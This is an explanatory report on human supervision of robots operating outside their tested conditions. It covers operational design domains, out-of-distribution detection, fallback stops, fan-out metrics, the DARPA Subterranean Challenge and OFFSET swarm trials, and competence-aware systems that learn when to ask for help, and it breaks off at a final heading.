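# How much human supervision robots need outside the conditions they were trained or tested in

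## What supervising a robot outside its tested conditions involves

Robot supervision is the work people do to watch, advise, stop or take over a machine that otherwise acts on its own. A robot usually needs the least supervision in the conditions where its developers trained and tested it. How much it needs elsewhere is hard to say, because nobody has run the tests that would settle it. This problem arises for warehouse machines, delivery drones, robotaxis and household robots.

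The engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) gives the example of a mobile robot that carries goods along warehouse aisles. Its developers have a map of the aisles and have tested the robot under the lighting, floor conditions, usual traffic and working distances from people found there, but they have not tested it at the loading dock. If a manager sends it to the dock anyway, it will face light that changes whenever a door opens, a floor that may be wet, and forklifts coming from directions it did not encounter in the aisles. Exponent classes such cases as functional insufficiency, meaning that the robot works as designed but still falls short in that setting.

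For a robot in a new environment, Exponent suggests adding sensors, limiting what the robot may do, having people supervise it, or setting new validation targets before deployment. Sensors and tests take time, but a supervisor can often start the same day, which is probably why supervision is so often used in place of evidence about how the robot performs there.

### Three departures from known conditions

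A robot's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions, such as places, roads, weather, speeds and tasks, for which its developers designed it. The term comes from road vehicles. The definition in *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles' rules for test cars, covers environmental and time-of-day restrictions and the traffic or road features that must be present or absent. The rules were approved on April 28, 2026, according to the department's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

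For robots in general, a group at the University of York uses a broader term, the operational domain model. This model is a document that people write, and it can be vague or wrong. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) shows why its level of detail matters. An office robot's model that lists "doors" is too coarse because some sensors cannot detect a translucent door, so the model should also record the door's material. But too much detail creates too many combinations to analyse.

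The trip to the dock takes the robot **out of its declared domain**. This should be the easiest departure to catch because the boundary is a line on a map. Hawkins and colleagues describe a less clear boundary, that of a farm robot whose domain includes rain but not snow. As the temperature drops, rain turns to sleet and then to snow, and the robot has no clear point at which to conclude that it has left its domain. Other people can also send a machine outside its domain. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) notes that when officials divert traffic off a freeway, the alternate route may lie outside a vehicle's ODD.

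An **out-of-distribution input** is a situation unlike the data from which a system learned. A robot can encounter one while complying with every stated limit, such as a pallet in mirrored wrapping in a permitted aisle. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use traffic signs to distinguish three cases. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain (ODD). A rare European sign is inside the ODD but appears in only a few training images. A model can also fail to learn a sign that is in its training data because of how the developers set up the training.

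A robot may also face **a change in the world that nobody recorded**. Someone reseals the aisle floor and it becomes more slippery, or the robot's brakes wear. The map is still right and the camera images look the same, but the robot now needs more room to stop. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a delivery drone whose motors slowly degrade until its learned model of its own flight becomes dangerously inaccurate.

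The robot itself may detect neither the strange pallet nor the slippery floor, and some notation helps explain why. Suppose *x* is the sensor data and *y* is the correct answer (what the object is, how far the robot will slide). Training gives the model an estimate of how *y* depends on *x*, written *p*(*y*|*x*). In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), changes but *p*(*y*|*x*) stays the same, as when a vision model trained on daytime images has to work at night. In a concept shift, *p*(*y*|*x*) itself changes, perhaps because of something the sensors never measured.

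In the pallet example, *x* is unusual, so there is something to detect, but the model's own confidence is a poor signal of it. A standard classifier divides all its confidence among the categories it has, with no share for "none of these", and Sinha and colleagues note that such networks often give wrong answers with high confidence on unfamiliar data. Calibration, which adjusts confidence to match the real error rate, is hard to keep accurate once conditions shift. Separate detectors can compare each input with the training data, but an unfamiliar input is not necessarily dangerous, and a detector that raised an alarm at every new label on a box would overload its supervisor with needless alarms. Sinha and colleagues therefore want monitors that predict whether the whole robot is about to perform badly.

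When the floor has been resealed, the inputs *x* can look ordinary, so a detector that checks only inputs can miss the change. A person or an automated system has to measure the results to catch signs such as stops that run slightly long.

### Forms of supervision, from most human effort to least

**Direct control** requires the most supervision. *Robotic Supervised Autonomy* (Li, 2019) describes teleoperation as a person at a console controlling the robot's movements, with no autonomy on the robot's part. Teleoperating a vehicle from a distance is remote driving, and California's definition of a remote driver covers real-time steering, braking, acceleration and gear changes. The driver must notice through cameras everything a driver on board would notice, and has about a second to react, minus the delay on the link. A robot moving at two metres a second covers a metre during a half-second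 delay.

In **continuous watching with power to override**, the robot acts while a person stands ready to intervene. California's test driver must supervise the vehicle from the driver's seat and be able to take over "immediately". The person has to notice that the robot is about to go wrong while it may still look fine.

Hawkins and colleagues doubt that people do this well. They cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise an automated car's steering after taking over. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car travels nearly a kilometre in that time. Drivers can brake much sooner, so the delay matters less where stopping is a good response. Watching is also dull, and people are known to become inattentive. Supervisors who seldom take over lose the skill, yet need it in the hardest situations. They may override a safe manoeuvre because they do not understand it. If it is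 unclear who has control during the switch, the person and the robot may both act, or neither may.

**Approval before each risky action** moves the check earlier. The warehouse robot stops at the forklift lane and waits for a person to agree that it may cross. The supervisor has to spot any problem with the proposed action from what the screen shows. They have more time because the robot waits, but an approval can become outdated if the gap in the traffic closes before the robot moves. The main weakness is that someone wrote the list of risky actions beforehand, with known conditions in mind, and any action not on the list goes ahead without approval. Driving at normal speed down a familiar aisle is unlikely to be on the list, though it is dangerous on the resealed floor.

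With **help on request**, the robot works alone and consults a person when it judges that it needs to. Li puts this at the top of his scale of supervised autonomy. On the road, it usually takes the form of remote assistance, in which a distant person gives advice but the vehicle controls its own movement. In California, a remote assistant may supply information, set a revised goal, or alert the system that it needs to fall back to a safe state, but may not drive. Remote assistance differs from remote driving in practice as well as in law, because a two-second delay in advice only prolongs the wait of a vehicle that is already waiting safely, while the same delay in steering may cause a collision.

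Response time still matters, because a person who has been looking at something else must make sense of an unfamiliar scene. California requires manufacturers of driverless cars to describe what triggers a call for assistance, the response times, the data the assistant receives, and the average and maximum delay on the link. The arrangement is attractive because one person can serve several robots, a number that researchers call fan-out. But it depends on how well the robot detects its own trouble. The robot will not call for help if it confidently misjudges the mirrored pallet or fails to detect the slippery floor.

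**Review afterwards** requires no real-time attention. Under the UN's first global rules on automated driving, manufacturers must monitor and report on how their vehicles perform after deployment, and the vehicles must store safety-relevant data (UN News, 2026). California asks for procedures for investigating incidents afterwards. A reviewer has days or weeks to study a failure but cannot prevent it. Review may still be the best of the five forms for detecting slow changes. A single long stop in an aisle means little to a person watching, but a reviewer can easily see in a log that stops have lengthened week by week over a month.

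Operators can combine these forms. The ranking by effort is rough, since a person who must approve forty small actions an hour may work harder than one who only watches.

### Fallback, and why stopping can be dangerous

Sometimes no supervisor answers in time, or none exists. A robot's fallback is what it does when it can no longer continue its task safely. The fallback is meant to bring the robot to a stable, stopped state, called the minimal risk condition. *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, lists typical reasons for needing to reach this state: a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the driving system, departure from the operational design domain (ODD), or a human driver who does not respond to a request to take over.

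California's requirement for a full stop is fairly new. A January draft of the rules, California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), shows the new wording beside the old, which referred only to a "low-risk operating condition". A stop is easier to verify, but it is not always low-risk. At the loading dock, a robot that stops where it first becomes uncertain may end up across the forklift lane, behind a reversing truck. Hawkins and colleagues describe a drone blown out to sea by a storm, where landing, the ordinary response, may be wrong.

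For cars, the question is where to stop. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) defines the minimal risk condition as both where the vehicle stops and what it does while stopped. The UN rules use the term "mitigated risk condition" and do not specify how to reach it. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lists stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway, and driving to the nearest parking spot. These options affect the car behind very differently. Stopping in a parking spot is presumably safest for everyone, but getting there means driving for longer with a system that has just reached its limits.

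*Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions because a vehicle that has lost one sensor can do more than one that has lost its brakes. The reporting rules seem to lag behind. In April 2026 SAE, the engineering society whose standard is the source of many of these terms, observed that the UN text requires a report when a vehicle fails to reach a minimal risk condition, but not when it reaches one in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other traffic on the way (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). If that gap remains, later reviews could miss some of the worst stops.

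### How the York guidance treats operation outside the domain

Developers can work most of this out before deployment, and SACE, which is guidance with no legal force, sets out a procedure. The procedure produces a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. Unusually, the argument has two main parts. Developers must show that the system is safe inside its modelled domain and that it stays sufficiently safe outside it.

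Hawkins and colleagues begin by describing the surroundings outside the tested conditions and searching them for hazards. They concede that this covers only what the analysts can imagine. For the warehouse robot, the dock is easy to imagine, so a developer who left it out would have little excuse.

Next, the developers must show that the robot can recognise the boundary. They examine four situations: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside, and re-entering. For each, they ask whether recognition could come too early or too late, be mistaken, or last too short or too long a time. Because sensors are noisy and slow, the guidance favours leaving a margin. For example, a drone that can fly in winds below 15 kilometres an hour might treat 12 as its limit.

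A robot is either inside or outside its domain, and either autonomous or not, which makes four states and twelve possible transitions between them. The state to worry about is autonomous operation outside the domain. A robot that is not operating autonomously should never enter this state, whether it starts inside or outside the domain, which rules out two of the twelve transitions. Sending the warehouse robot to the dock under manual control and then pressing "resume" would be one of them.

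The developers then choose a minimum risk strategy for time spent outside the tested conditions. The robot might return to those conditions, as a submersible that has sunk too deep can rise again. It might switch to self-protective behaviours, like a spacecraft's safe mode, or hand over to a person where that is possible. The developers must write down why the strategy is sufficient, considering which risks the people affected are prepared to accept, and then verify that the robot carries it out. If the strategy relies on an operator taking over, they have to deal with the 35 seconds, the boredom of watching and the operator's loss of practice.

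The procedure covers work before deployment, not the management of a robot in service, and it takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given. It produces a record of what the developers expected to happen outside the domain, which is useful when something goes wrong there, but it does not yield a number of supervisors or a maximum response time.

### Who may have to answer

If the robot injures someone at the dock, responsibility may be shared among the supervisor, who may have missed the danger or approved a bad action; the operating company, which sent the robot there and decided how many people would watch it; and the designer, who set the robot's operating limits and chose its fallback. Exponent links the division of responsibility among developer, deployer and operator to the level of automation, since a user has less to do when the machine provides its own fallback. In California,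 when police allege that a car broke a traffic law in autonomous mode, the notice goes to the manufacturer. Hawkins and colleagues say that the engineers who judge a risk acceptable are often not the people who bear it.

Whether a robot can be responsible for anything is another question. Some philosophers argue that nobody is responsible for certain failures of machines that learn, a position known as the responsibility gap.

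## One operator and many robots in unknown terrain: the DARPA field trials

Since 2003 robotics researchers have had a formula for fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise effectively. It depends on two quantities. Neglect tolerance (NT) is how long a robot's performance stays acceptable while nobody attends to it. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person must attend to the robot to restore its performance. The formula is

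fan-out = NT / IT + 1

The idea of fan-out comes from Brigham Young University in Utah. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich) set out the idea, and *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood) described how to measure it. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) then showed how to estimate it from experiments with a single robot.

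Suppose a search robot in an open car park runs for 9 minutes before it needs help, and helping it takes 1 minute. In those 9 minutes the supervisor can help nine other robots, so the fan-out, the number of robots one person can run, is ten. In a collapsed building, with the same supervisor and screen, each of these robots gets stuck after 2 minutes and takes 2 minutes to free. The supervisor has time for only one other robot, so fan-out falls to two. A manager who staffed the building search from the car-park figures would send a fifth of the supervisors it needs.

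Olsen and Goodrich also express this as the share of the supervisor's time that each robot takes up, IT / (IT + NT). That share is a tenth in the car park and half in the building. Fan-out is one divided by the share.

For teams whose robots differ, Crandall and colleagues use a stricter test, which requires each robot to be able to wait while the supervisor helps all the others. If one of the ten car-park robots strays into the collapsed building, it can wait only 2 minutes. The supervisor can help two others in that time, so the workable team shrinks from ten to three. A supervisor who visited that robot more often than the rest could manage five.

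To measure NT, Crandall and colleagues had 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes. They interrupted each student's control of a robot for set periods, during which the student did arithmetic or worked with a second robot. After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot following a list of waypoints was still working at about 40 per cent of its capacity. Robots under joystick control, or with instructions only for the next junction, had fallen to zero or nearly zero.

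They then repeated part of the test with a real robot in a condemned building. Waypoints had performed better in the simulator, but in the building the junction-by-junction method reached higher performance, though it still decayed faster under neglect. Waypoints did worse there mainly because the real robot often misjudged its position, so it did not always go to the waypoint. A value of NT is therefore reliable only for the kind of place where it was measured.

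### Why the formula overstates capacity

With ten robots, the supervisor in the car park has no spare time and can keep up only if the robots need help strictly in turn. Real robots get stuck at irregular intervals, sometimes two or three at once, so some have to wait.

In a standard queueing model, both times vary at random (with exponential distributions) but keep the same averages of 9 minutes and 1 minute. Each of the ten robots then waits about 2 minutes, on average, for its 1 minute of help, so it is out of action for a quarter of the time instead of a tenth. With five robots, the average wait falls to about half a minute.

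The supervisor also has to work out what is happening to each robot before helping it. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on an interface for drone fleets, divides this situational awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A person who has just dealt with nine other robots has probably lost most of this awareness for the tenth. If regaining it takes a minute, IT in the car park doubles and fan-out drops from ten to five. The robot's performance may also keep falling during that minute.

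Olsen and Goodrich thought this was probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots. They also expected each interaction to take more effort in a larger team, because the supervisor has more robots to choose between and more to remember. If so, an IT measured with one robot underestimates the IT in a team of ten.

Somebody also has to know which robot needs help. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that quickly approaches its target while heading into a dead end, so its measured progress looks excellent. Software can rank the robots by apparent need, but it may keep sending the supervisor back to a robot they should abandon because its wheel is broken. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, point out that the usual model also leaves out false alarms. A robot that fails without detecting the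 failure, like the one on the resealed warehouse floor, is never put in the queue for the supervisor's attention.

Measured fan-out, the number of robots one operator can control at once, has been modest. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood found in simulation that the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 for robots that could plan and 1.66 for robots that could not.

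People sometimes work faster than the formula predicts, though. Crandall and colleagues gave 24 people three robots each and asked them to collect goals in a maze. The predicted times were about right for simple mazes, but in complex ones, with the less autonomous robots, people finished much faster than predicted. They had so much to do that they parked the robots in different regions and ignored any robot that had no goal nearby. This worked because any robot could collect any goal, whereas the formula is for robots that cannot do each other's jobs.

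### The Subterranean Challenge: one supervisor and unreliable radio

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the Subterranean Challenge, a three-year, $82 million competition in underground exploration. In the September 2021 final, teams had to explore and map a course with tunnel, urban and cave sections without knowing its layout.

*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules. Only one member of each team, the Human Supervisor, could manage the robots during the run. Four others could help set them up in the half hour beforehand. The robots then had 60 minutes to find 40 objects, including mannequins, backpacks, phones and gas-filled rooms. A team earned a point for correctly identifying an object's type and reporting its position to within 5 metres. DARPA limited the number of reports to discourage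 guessing.

CERBERUS, an international group made up mostly of universities, and CSIRO Data61, led by Australia's national science agency, each scored 23 points, and CERBERUS won on a tie-break. Each team therefore missed 17 of the 40 objects.

Autonomy was essential because rock blocks radio, according to *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing*, a 2021 account of the CSIRO entry. In the formula, a robot out of radio range counts as neglected, however much time its supervisor has. Olsen and Goodrich had already compared communication delays with neglect. A robot that needs help every 2 minutes is of little use 10 minutes beyond the last radio relay, even with its own supervisor. Underground, then, a team needs robots with a long NT before it can consider fan-out.

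CERBERUS relied mainly on four-legged robots. Some, called Explorers, went deep into the course to look for objects, while others, called Carriers, dropped radio relays along the way. The robots could locate themselves without contacting the base station. One walking controller handled every section, so nobody had to tell the legged robots whether they were on stairs or rubble. The team had trained the controller in simulation on random terrain, with varying ground friction and robot weight. They also added disturbances so that it would learn not to rely on its terrain map when the map was wrong.

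This left the supervisor with high-level commands for every robot except a wheeled one that pulled a 300-metre optical cable into the course to extend the network. The supervisor drove that robot by remote control. Its NT was close to zero, but the cable gave it the best connection.

CSIRO's supervisor could choose among four modes: remote driving, setting waypoints, "directed autonomy" and full autonomy. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) reports that directed autonomy worked best in the competition. In this mode, the robots divided tasks among themselves through an allocation system. They also exchanged maps, so one robot could explore a side passage that another had left. The supervisor checked the objects the robots detected, such as backpacks, before submitting them for scoring. This seems a sensible use of a person, since the check can wait a minute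 and a wrong report uses up one of the team's attempts.

People stepped in because of software faults as well as difficult ground. Tranzatto and colleagues note that the supervisor of another team, Coordinated Robotics, sometimes drove robots through narrow passages by hand. *CERBERUS* (2022) describes an earlier round of the competition in which a software bug kept sending a walking robot home when it should have been exploring. The supervisor had to step in more often after about 38 minutes, and at 54 minutes they gave up on autonomous exploration and set every waypoint by hand.

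Managing the task list also burdened the supervisor. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022) describes an assistant program that took over planning and scheduling, which had previously required a colleague with a paper checklist. The number of tasks on the program's screen grew in proportion to the number of robots, and the list became awkward to use when the supervisor had to postpone tasks or do them out of order.

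No team ran the final course with two supervisors, or with none, so the scores do not reveal how much the supervisors contributed.

### OFFSET: one commander and about a hundred robots

DARPA's OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme, which began in 2017, aimed for much larger teams. Small infantry units were to use large groups of air and ground robots in cities, according to DARPA's *OFFSET swarms take flight*. Two contractors built competing systems, one of which was intended to let a single operator command more than 150 vehicles (*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, 2023).

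The other team, led by Raytheon BBN, measured how the job affected the operator. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report on the team's final exercise, held in November 2021 at a mock town on the US Army's Fort Campbell base. They conclude that one person can supervise such a swarm.

The "swarm commander" worked out of sight of the robots, viewing a three-dimensional model of the town in a virtual-reality headset. The commander mostly gave orders to groups of robots, first starting sections of a mission plan the team had prepared and then issuing further orders, such as to survey a building. Software could pick suitable robots nearby, and the robots planned their own routes. If robots blocked each other's way, they first tried to resolve it themselves. The commander could nudge a robot that stayed stuck, stop it or call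 it back.

One person can command a hundred robots instead of eight by giving orders to groups. By the earlier car-park figures, ten groups of ten robots take no more attention than ten single robots, provided each group needs only one instruction at a time. The advantage disappears whenever the commander has to pick out individual robots.

The figure of 100 is a count of different robots used over a two-hour shift, some of them simulated. On November 16, when official visitors came to watch, the team set out 91 physical robots, and the commander deployed 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. The team then added 30 simulated robots, and the total for the shift reached 103. The largest physical swarm, 140 robots, was deployed two days later, but two commanders shared it.

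To estimate workload, the researchers fitted the commanders with a microphone and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. A meter measured noise in the room. Every five seconds, neural networks turned these signals into scores for mental, physical, speech and hearing load. The researchers combined the scores into one number from 0 to 100 and counted 60 or more as overload. An eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so for visual load they used an average from a computer model of a different supervision task.

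Overload made up 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or about 3 per cent. At one estimate every five seconds, that is roughly half an hour in 17 hours. It occurred in eight of the twelve shifts, and its share was 16 per cent while the visitors were watching on November 16. *GURU* (2026), on supervising teams of aircraft, accurately describes the same data as workload that repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. The low average is less reassuring if overload comes when the robots most need a person than if it comes at random moments.

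The best evidence on this comes from the following day, when the radio network kept failing. The commander's longest stretch of overload in the whole exercise lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, as the commander tried to get orders through to a group of just 30 simulated robots. Half an hour later, more than 100 simulated robots were at work, and the commander's load mostly stayed in the normal range. Whether the system was working seems to have mattered much more than how many robots were in it.

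The wind that afternoon was also stronger than any the team had flown in, with gusts reaching 28 miles an hour. Soon after launch, drones of one older model began dropping from the sky. Colleagues urged the commander to bring the drones back, but the commander's display was not receiving the robots' positions, so no recall orders could go out until the team restored the link. Adams and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the falls is that the wind tilted the drones beyond their configured limit and they stopped correcting. One cause affected many robots at once, which the fan-out formula cannot represent.

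The commanders' accounts are consistent with this. One felt "red lined" when they could not trust the automatic selection of robots and had to choose them one by one. At one point they had to launch only simulated drones from a list that also contained real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. Another time, the robots' reported positions were at least half a minute out of date, which the commander described as "flying blind".

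The workload figures are best treated as rough. The neural networks came from a study of people supervising a single remotely piloted aircraft. Using an average for visual load hides any moment when the commander had too much to look at, and watching the display was a large part of the job. But nerves probably inflated some scores, since one commander registered a physical overload while hardly exerting themselves. The commanders rated their own workload at 33 on average, while the sensor estimate was about 47. *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025) estimates visual load from pupil size, blinks and eye movements, which may improve that part of the measurement.

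"One human" also leaves out many people the swarm needed. Only the commander gave the robots orders, but someone else ran the software that sent them, safety spotters watched from the field, and others changed the drones' batteries, which lasted 10 to 20 minutes.

### What carries over to other robots

Both commanders had helped develop the system, had been on the project for four years, and used the interface for several hours a week. A newly hired operator would presumably take longer to make sense of an unfamiliar situation, which would raise IT and lower fan-out.

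The OFFSET team also had a three-dimensional map of the town and floor plans for some of the buildings. The objects the robots had to find carried printed markers that cameras can read easily. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that real objects could cause more false detections and more work for the commander. The Subterranean Challenge is the better test for unfamiliar terrain, even though its robot teams were smaller.

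The biggest difference is what happens when a robot fails. OFFSET's robots cost between about $750 and $3,900 each, and the town had no residents. NT depends on the threshold for acceptable performance, and an army that can accept losing a few drones in an afternoon can set it low. A drone that falls on an empty training ground only needs to be repaired. If the same drone is over a school, its NT is only as long as the time it would take to hurt someone, unless it has a fallback that works without a supervisor. The number of robotaxis per remote helper also depends on the consequences of a failure.

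Civil rules in the United States are still far from allowing these ratios. According to *GURU*, a person needs a waiver to fly more than one small drone at a time. When Oregon State University announced the OFFSET results, Adams called them a first step towards the data a drone delivery service would need, not "a final solution".

No field trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured the ratio again. The closest study is *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, which Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) ran with Wing, a drone delivery company. Pilots supervised simulated deliveries around Dallas and Fort Worth, first with a target of 25 to 30 drones in the air and later with 80 to 100. Overall workload did not differ significantly, and the pilots' situational awareness was good or very good throughout. The researchers conclude that the results "debunk" the theory that more drones make a pilot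 perform worse.

The study supports a narrower conclusion, that extra drones add little work while the drones can handle what happens to them. Only about six pilots flew with the larger fleet, and a study that small can easily miss a real difference. Those pilots all flew with it in their second session, when they had already practised. The surprises were passing aircraft and bad weather, which the researchers chose because pilots meet them on an ordinary shift. The researchers planned a second phase to test factors they do expect to affect pilots, such as a larger or more varied area.

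## A robot that learns where it needs supervision: competence-aware autonomy

Neglect tolerance is averaged over a whole environment, but a robot may handle most of that environment and get stuck on one kind of obstacle. A competence-aware system (CAS) estimates how much supervision it needs for each action in each situation. It revises those estimates as people approve, reject or interrupt its actions.

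Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) introduced competence-aware autonomy in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*. They argue that developers cannot determine the right amount of autonomy before deployment, because nobody can fully describe the environment and early tests may make a robot look more capable than it is.

### Planning over actions and levels

An ordinary planning program works with states (*s*), such as "in front of a closed door", and actions (*a*), such as "open it". It has a model of how likely each action is to lead to each new state, and a penalty for each action. It uses these to find the way to the goal with the lowest total penalty.

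A CAS chooses a pair, (*a*, *l*), where *l* is a level of autonomy:

- Level 0: a person does the action.
- Level 1: the robot proposes the action and waits for approval.
- Level 2: the robot acts while a person watches, ready to take over.
- Level 3: the robot acts alone.

The planner adds a penalty for human effort to the action's ordinary penalty. It may use only the levels of autonomy that people have allowed for that action in that state. These restrictions can include legal limits, such as a ban on autonomous driving near schools.

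The person's responses are called feedback signals. At level 1, the person approves or refuses. At level 2, the person either overrides the robot or sends no signal. The robot keeps a feedback profile, λ, which estimates how likely each signal is for a given state, action and level. In the experiments, the robot starts by treating all signals as equally likely and updates λ from the record.

The planner uses λ to predict what will happen. At level 1, the action goes ahead with the probability that the person approves it, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. At level 2, the action runs as the robot's own model predicts unless the person overrides it, in which case the prediction comes from an estimate of what people do when they take over. At level 3, nobody is involved, so the prediction comes entirely from the robot's own model.

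Competence is then the cheapest level for an action in a state:

competence(*s*, *a*) = the level *l* with the lowest *q*(*s*, *a*, *l*)

Here *q* is the expected total cost of doing *a* at level *l* and then continuing to the goal at the lowest expected cost, calculated with the person's true response rates instead of the robot's estimates. Competence normally means how reliably a robot can do a task without help, but here it depends on both the robot and the supervisor. A robot with a nervous supervisor can have lower competence than an identical robot with a confident one.

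To find the best level, the robot sometimes has to try a new one. Under a rule called gated exploration, it must get a person's permission before trying a level that is not yet allowed, and it can move only one level at a time. Basich and colleagues prove that the robot will eventually settle on the best level in every situation, provided that each one keeps recurring, the person's responses follow a stable pattern, and the person would permit each step on the way. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), a later and fuller account, adds a proof that a robot that starts within the levels its supervisor would allow will stay within them. Both proofs hold even if the supervisor is wrong about what is safe.

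### A worked example with two kinds of door

Basich and colleagues mention a robot that can open doors by pushing but not by pulling. Suppose a person spends 60 seconds opening a door for the robot, 10 answering a request from it and 20 watching it make an attempt. If the robot fails with nobody watching, someone spends 300 seconds finding and freeing it. These numbers are invented and cover only staff time.

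The robot fails at 1 per cent of push doors and 80 per cent of pull doors. The person approves 95 per cent of requests at push doors and 5 per cent at pull doors. When watching, the person overrides 5 per cent of attempts at push doors and 90 per cent at pull doors, always in time to prevent a failure. After a refusal or an override, the person opens the door.

Asking at a push door therefore costs 10 seconds for the answer, 0.05 × 60 for refusals and 0.95 × 0.01 × 300 for approved attempts that fail, or about 16 seconds in all. The other costs follow in the same way:

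| Level | Push door | Pull door | Robot cannot tell which |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: person opens it | 60 | **60** | 60 |
| 1: person approves | 16 | 79 | **47** |
| 2: person watches | 23 | 74 | 49 |
| 3: robot alone | **3** | 240 | 122 |

The robot should open push doors alone and leave pull doors to the person without asking for approval, because the person would nearly always refuse and then have to open the door anyway. The robot has to learn how often the person approves at each type of door. If it has asked 20 times at push doors and received 19 approvals, its simplest estimate is 95 per cent.

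The last column is for a robot that registers only "closed door", in a building with equal numbers of each kind of door. About half its requests are approved, apparently at random, so it keeps asking at every door, which takes an average of 47 seconds per door. If it could tell the doors apart, the average would fall to about 32 seconds. A third of the supervision is therefore needed only because the robot's description of a door doesn't include its kind.

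### How far human involvement fell

In the first experiment, Basich and colleagues simulated a robot delivering packages on a campus with crosswalks and doors. On its first trip along a fixed route, a person took part in 58 per cent of its actions, mostly by approving them. By trip 25 the figure had risen to 87.5 per cent, because the robot was trying out level 2 and a person had to watch half of its actions. By trip 150 it had fallen to 12.5 per cent. The person did those actions entirely, and the robot did the rest alone.

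The robot needed about 275 responses from the person to get there. When the route changed each time, it needed about 375 responses and 450 trips to choose the best level of autonomy almost everywhere. An operator would have to provide enough staff for the early peak in supervision, which was higher than the amount needed at the start.

The 2022 paper adds a baseline by comparing a simulated competence-aware car on a road map of Amherst, Massachusetts, with the same car always driving under human supervision. On one route, the competence-aware car had clearly lower costs after fewer than 40 responses, while the always-supervised car needed interventions at a steady rate throughout. Some of the reduction came from learning to avoid the town centre and the university, where pedestrians and blocked views would have meant more help. That is sensible for a car with a choice of routes, but a robot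 can't do the same if the loading dock it has to reach is in a difficult area.

All the supervisors in these experiments were computer programs that followed fixed rules, with some random errors.

### Finding the feature that is missing

*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, a second paper from 2020, by Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, deals with the robot that cannot tell its doors apart. If people are mostly consistent, responses that look random suggest that they are using information the robot's model leaves out. The robot may already get that information from its sensors but not use it when planning.

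The program looks for a situation where it has many responses (at least 30 in the experiment) but still cannot confidently predict the next one. It then checks which unused features vary with the responses. It retrains the feedback profile with the most promising feature included, using three quarters of the data, and tests the profile on the rest. If the predictions improve enough, the program adds the feature to the robot's description of the world, with no extra work for the supervisor.

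In the campus simulation, the robot initially used only the traffic at each crosswalk and whether a door was open or closed. The simulated person also considered visibility at the crosswalk, the door's weight, and whether it had to be pushed or pulled. Basich and colleagues added misleading clues, such as a building where door colour matched weight exactly, and made 5 per cent of the person's responses random.

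With changing routes, the robot found the right features, ignored the decoys and reached the best level in nearly all states. A standard CAS, which could not add features, improved by only a few percentage points. On a fixed route, the standard system chose the best level in fewer than 40 per cent of the states it visited, more than 40 percentage points behind the improved system, even though it had received over 100 more responses.

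The improved robot used only one crosswalk on the fixed route, so it never learned that visibility mattered. A robot cannot learn that a feature matters until it has seen the feature vary. A robot that has worked only on dry floors, for example, has no data from which to learn that wet floors need more supervision. The method also needs a sensor that can detect the feature or something correlated with it. The group lists black ice among the dangers that a robot's sensors may miss.

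### Asking about each unfamiliar place

A CAS has a list of possible situations, and a new place may not resemble any of them. Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx (2020), in *Robotic self-assessment of competence*, start from that problem. Their program, developed at the Dutch research organisation TNO, turns each camera image into a list of numbers and measures its distance, *d*, from the nearest place it remembers. The probability that the robot knows the place is

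*P*(known) = exp(−*d*²/*S*²)

The researchers used a large collection of photographs of places to set *S* so that a typical pair of related scenes, such as a park and a forest, gives a probability of 0.5. The probability falls to about 0.06 for scenes twice as far apart. If it is too low, the robot asks a person whether it is competent there. Otherwise, it reuses the answer for the nearest remembered place.

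In a test, the program looked for people in images that a robot had recorded in an office building. In the first corridor, it asked a person whether it could detect people there, and the person confirmed that it could. It applied that answer to the other corridors. It asked again in a laboratory, where desks and chairs hid people, and the person said that it was not competent there. It did not ask any questions on a second pass.

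Competence here has its ordinary meaning. The robot needs far fewer answers than a CAS, but each answer covers much more. One "yes" in a corridor applies to every corridor that looks similar, including one where the floor has just been resealed. The demonstration used one building and included no error rates, so it shows how the method works but not how often it would be wrong.

### Asking according to the supervisor's trust

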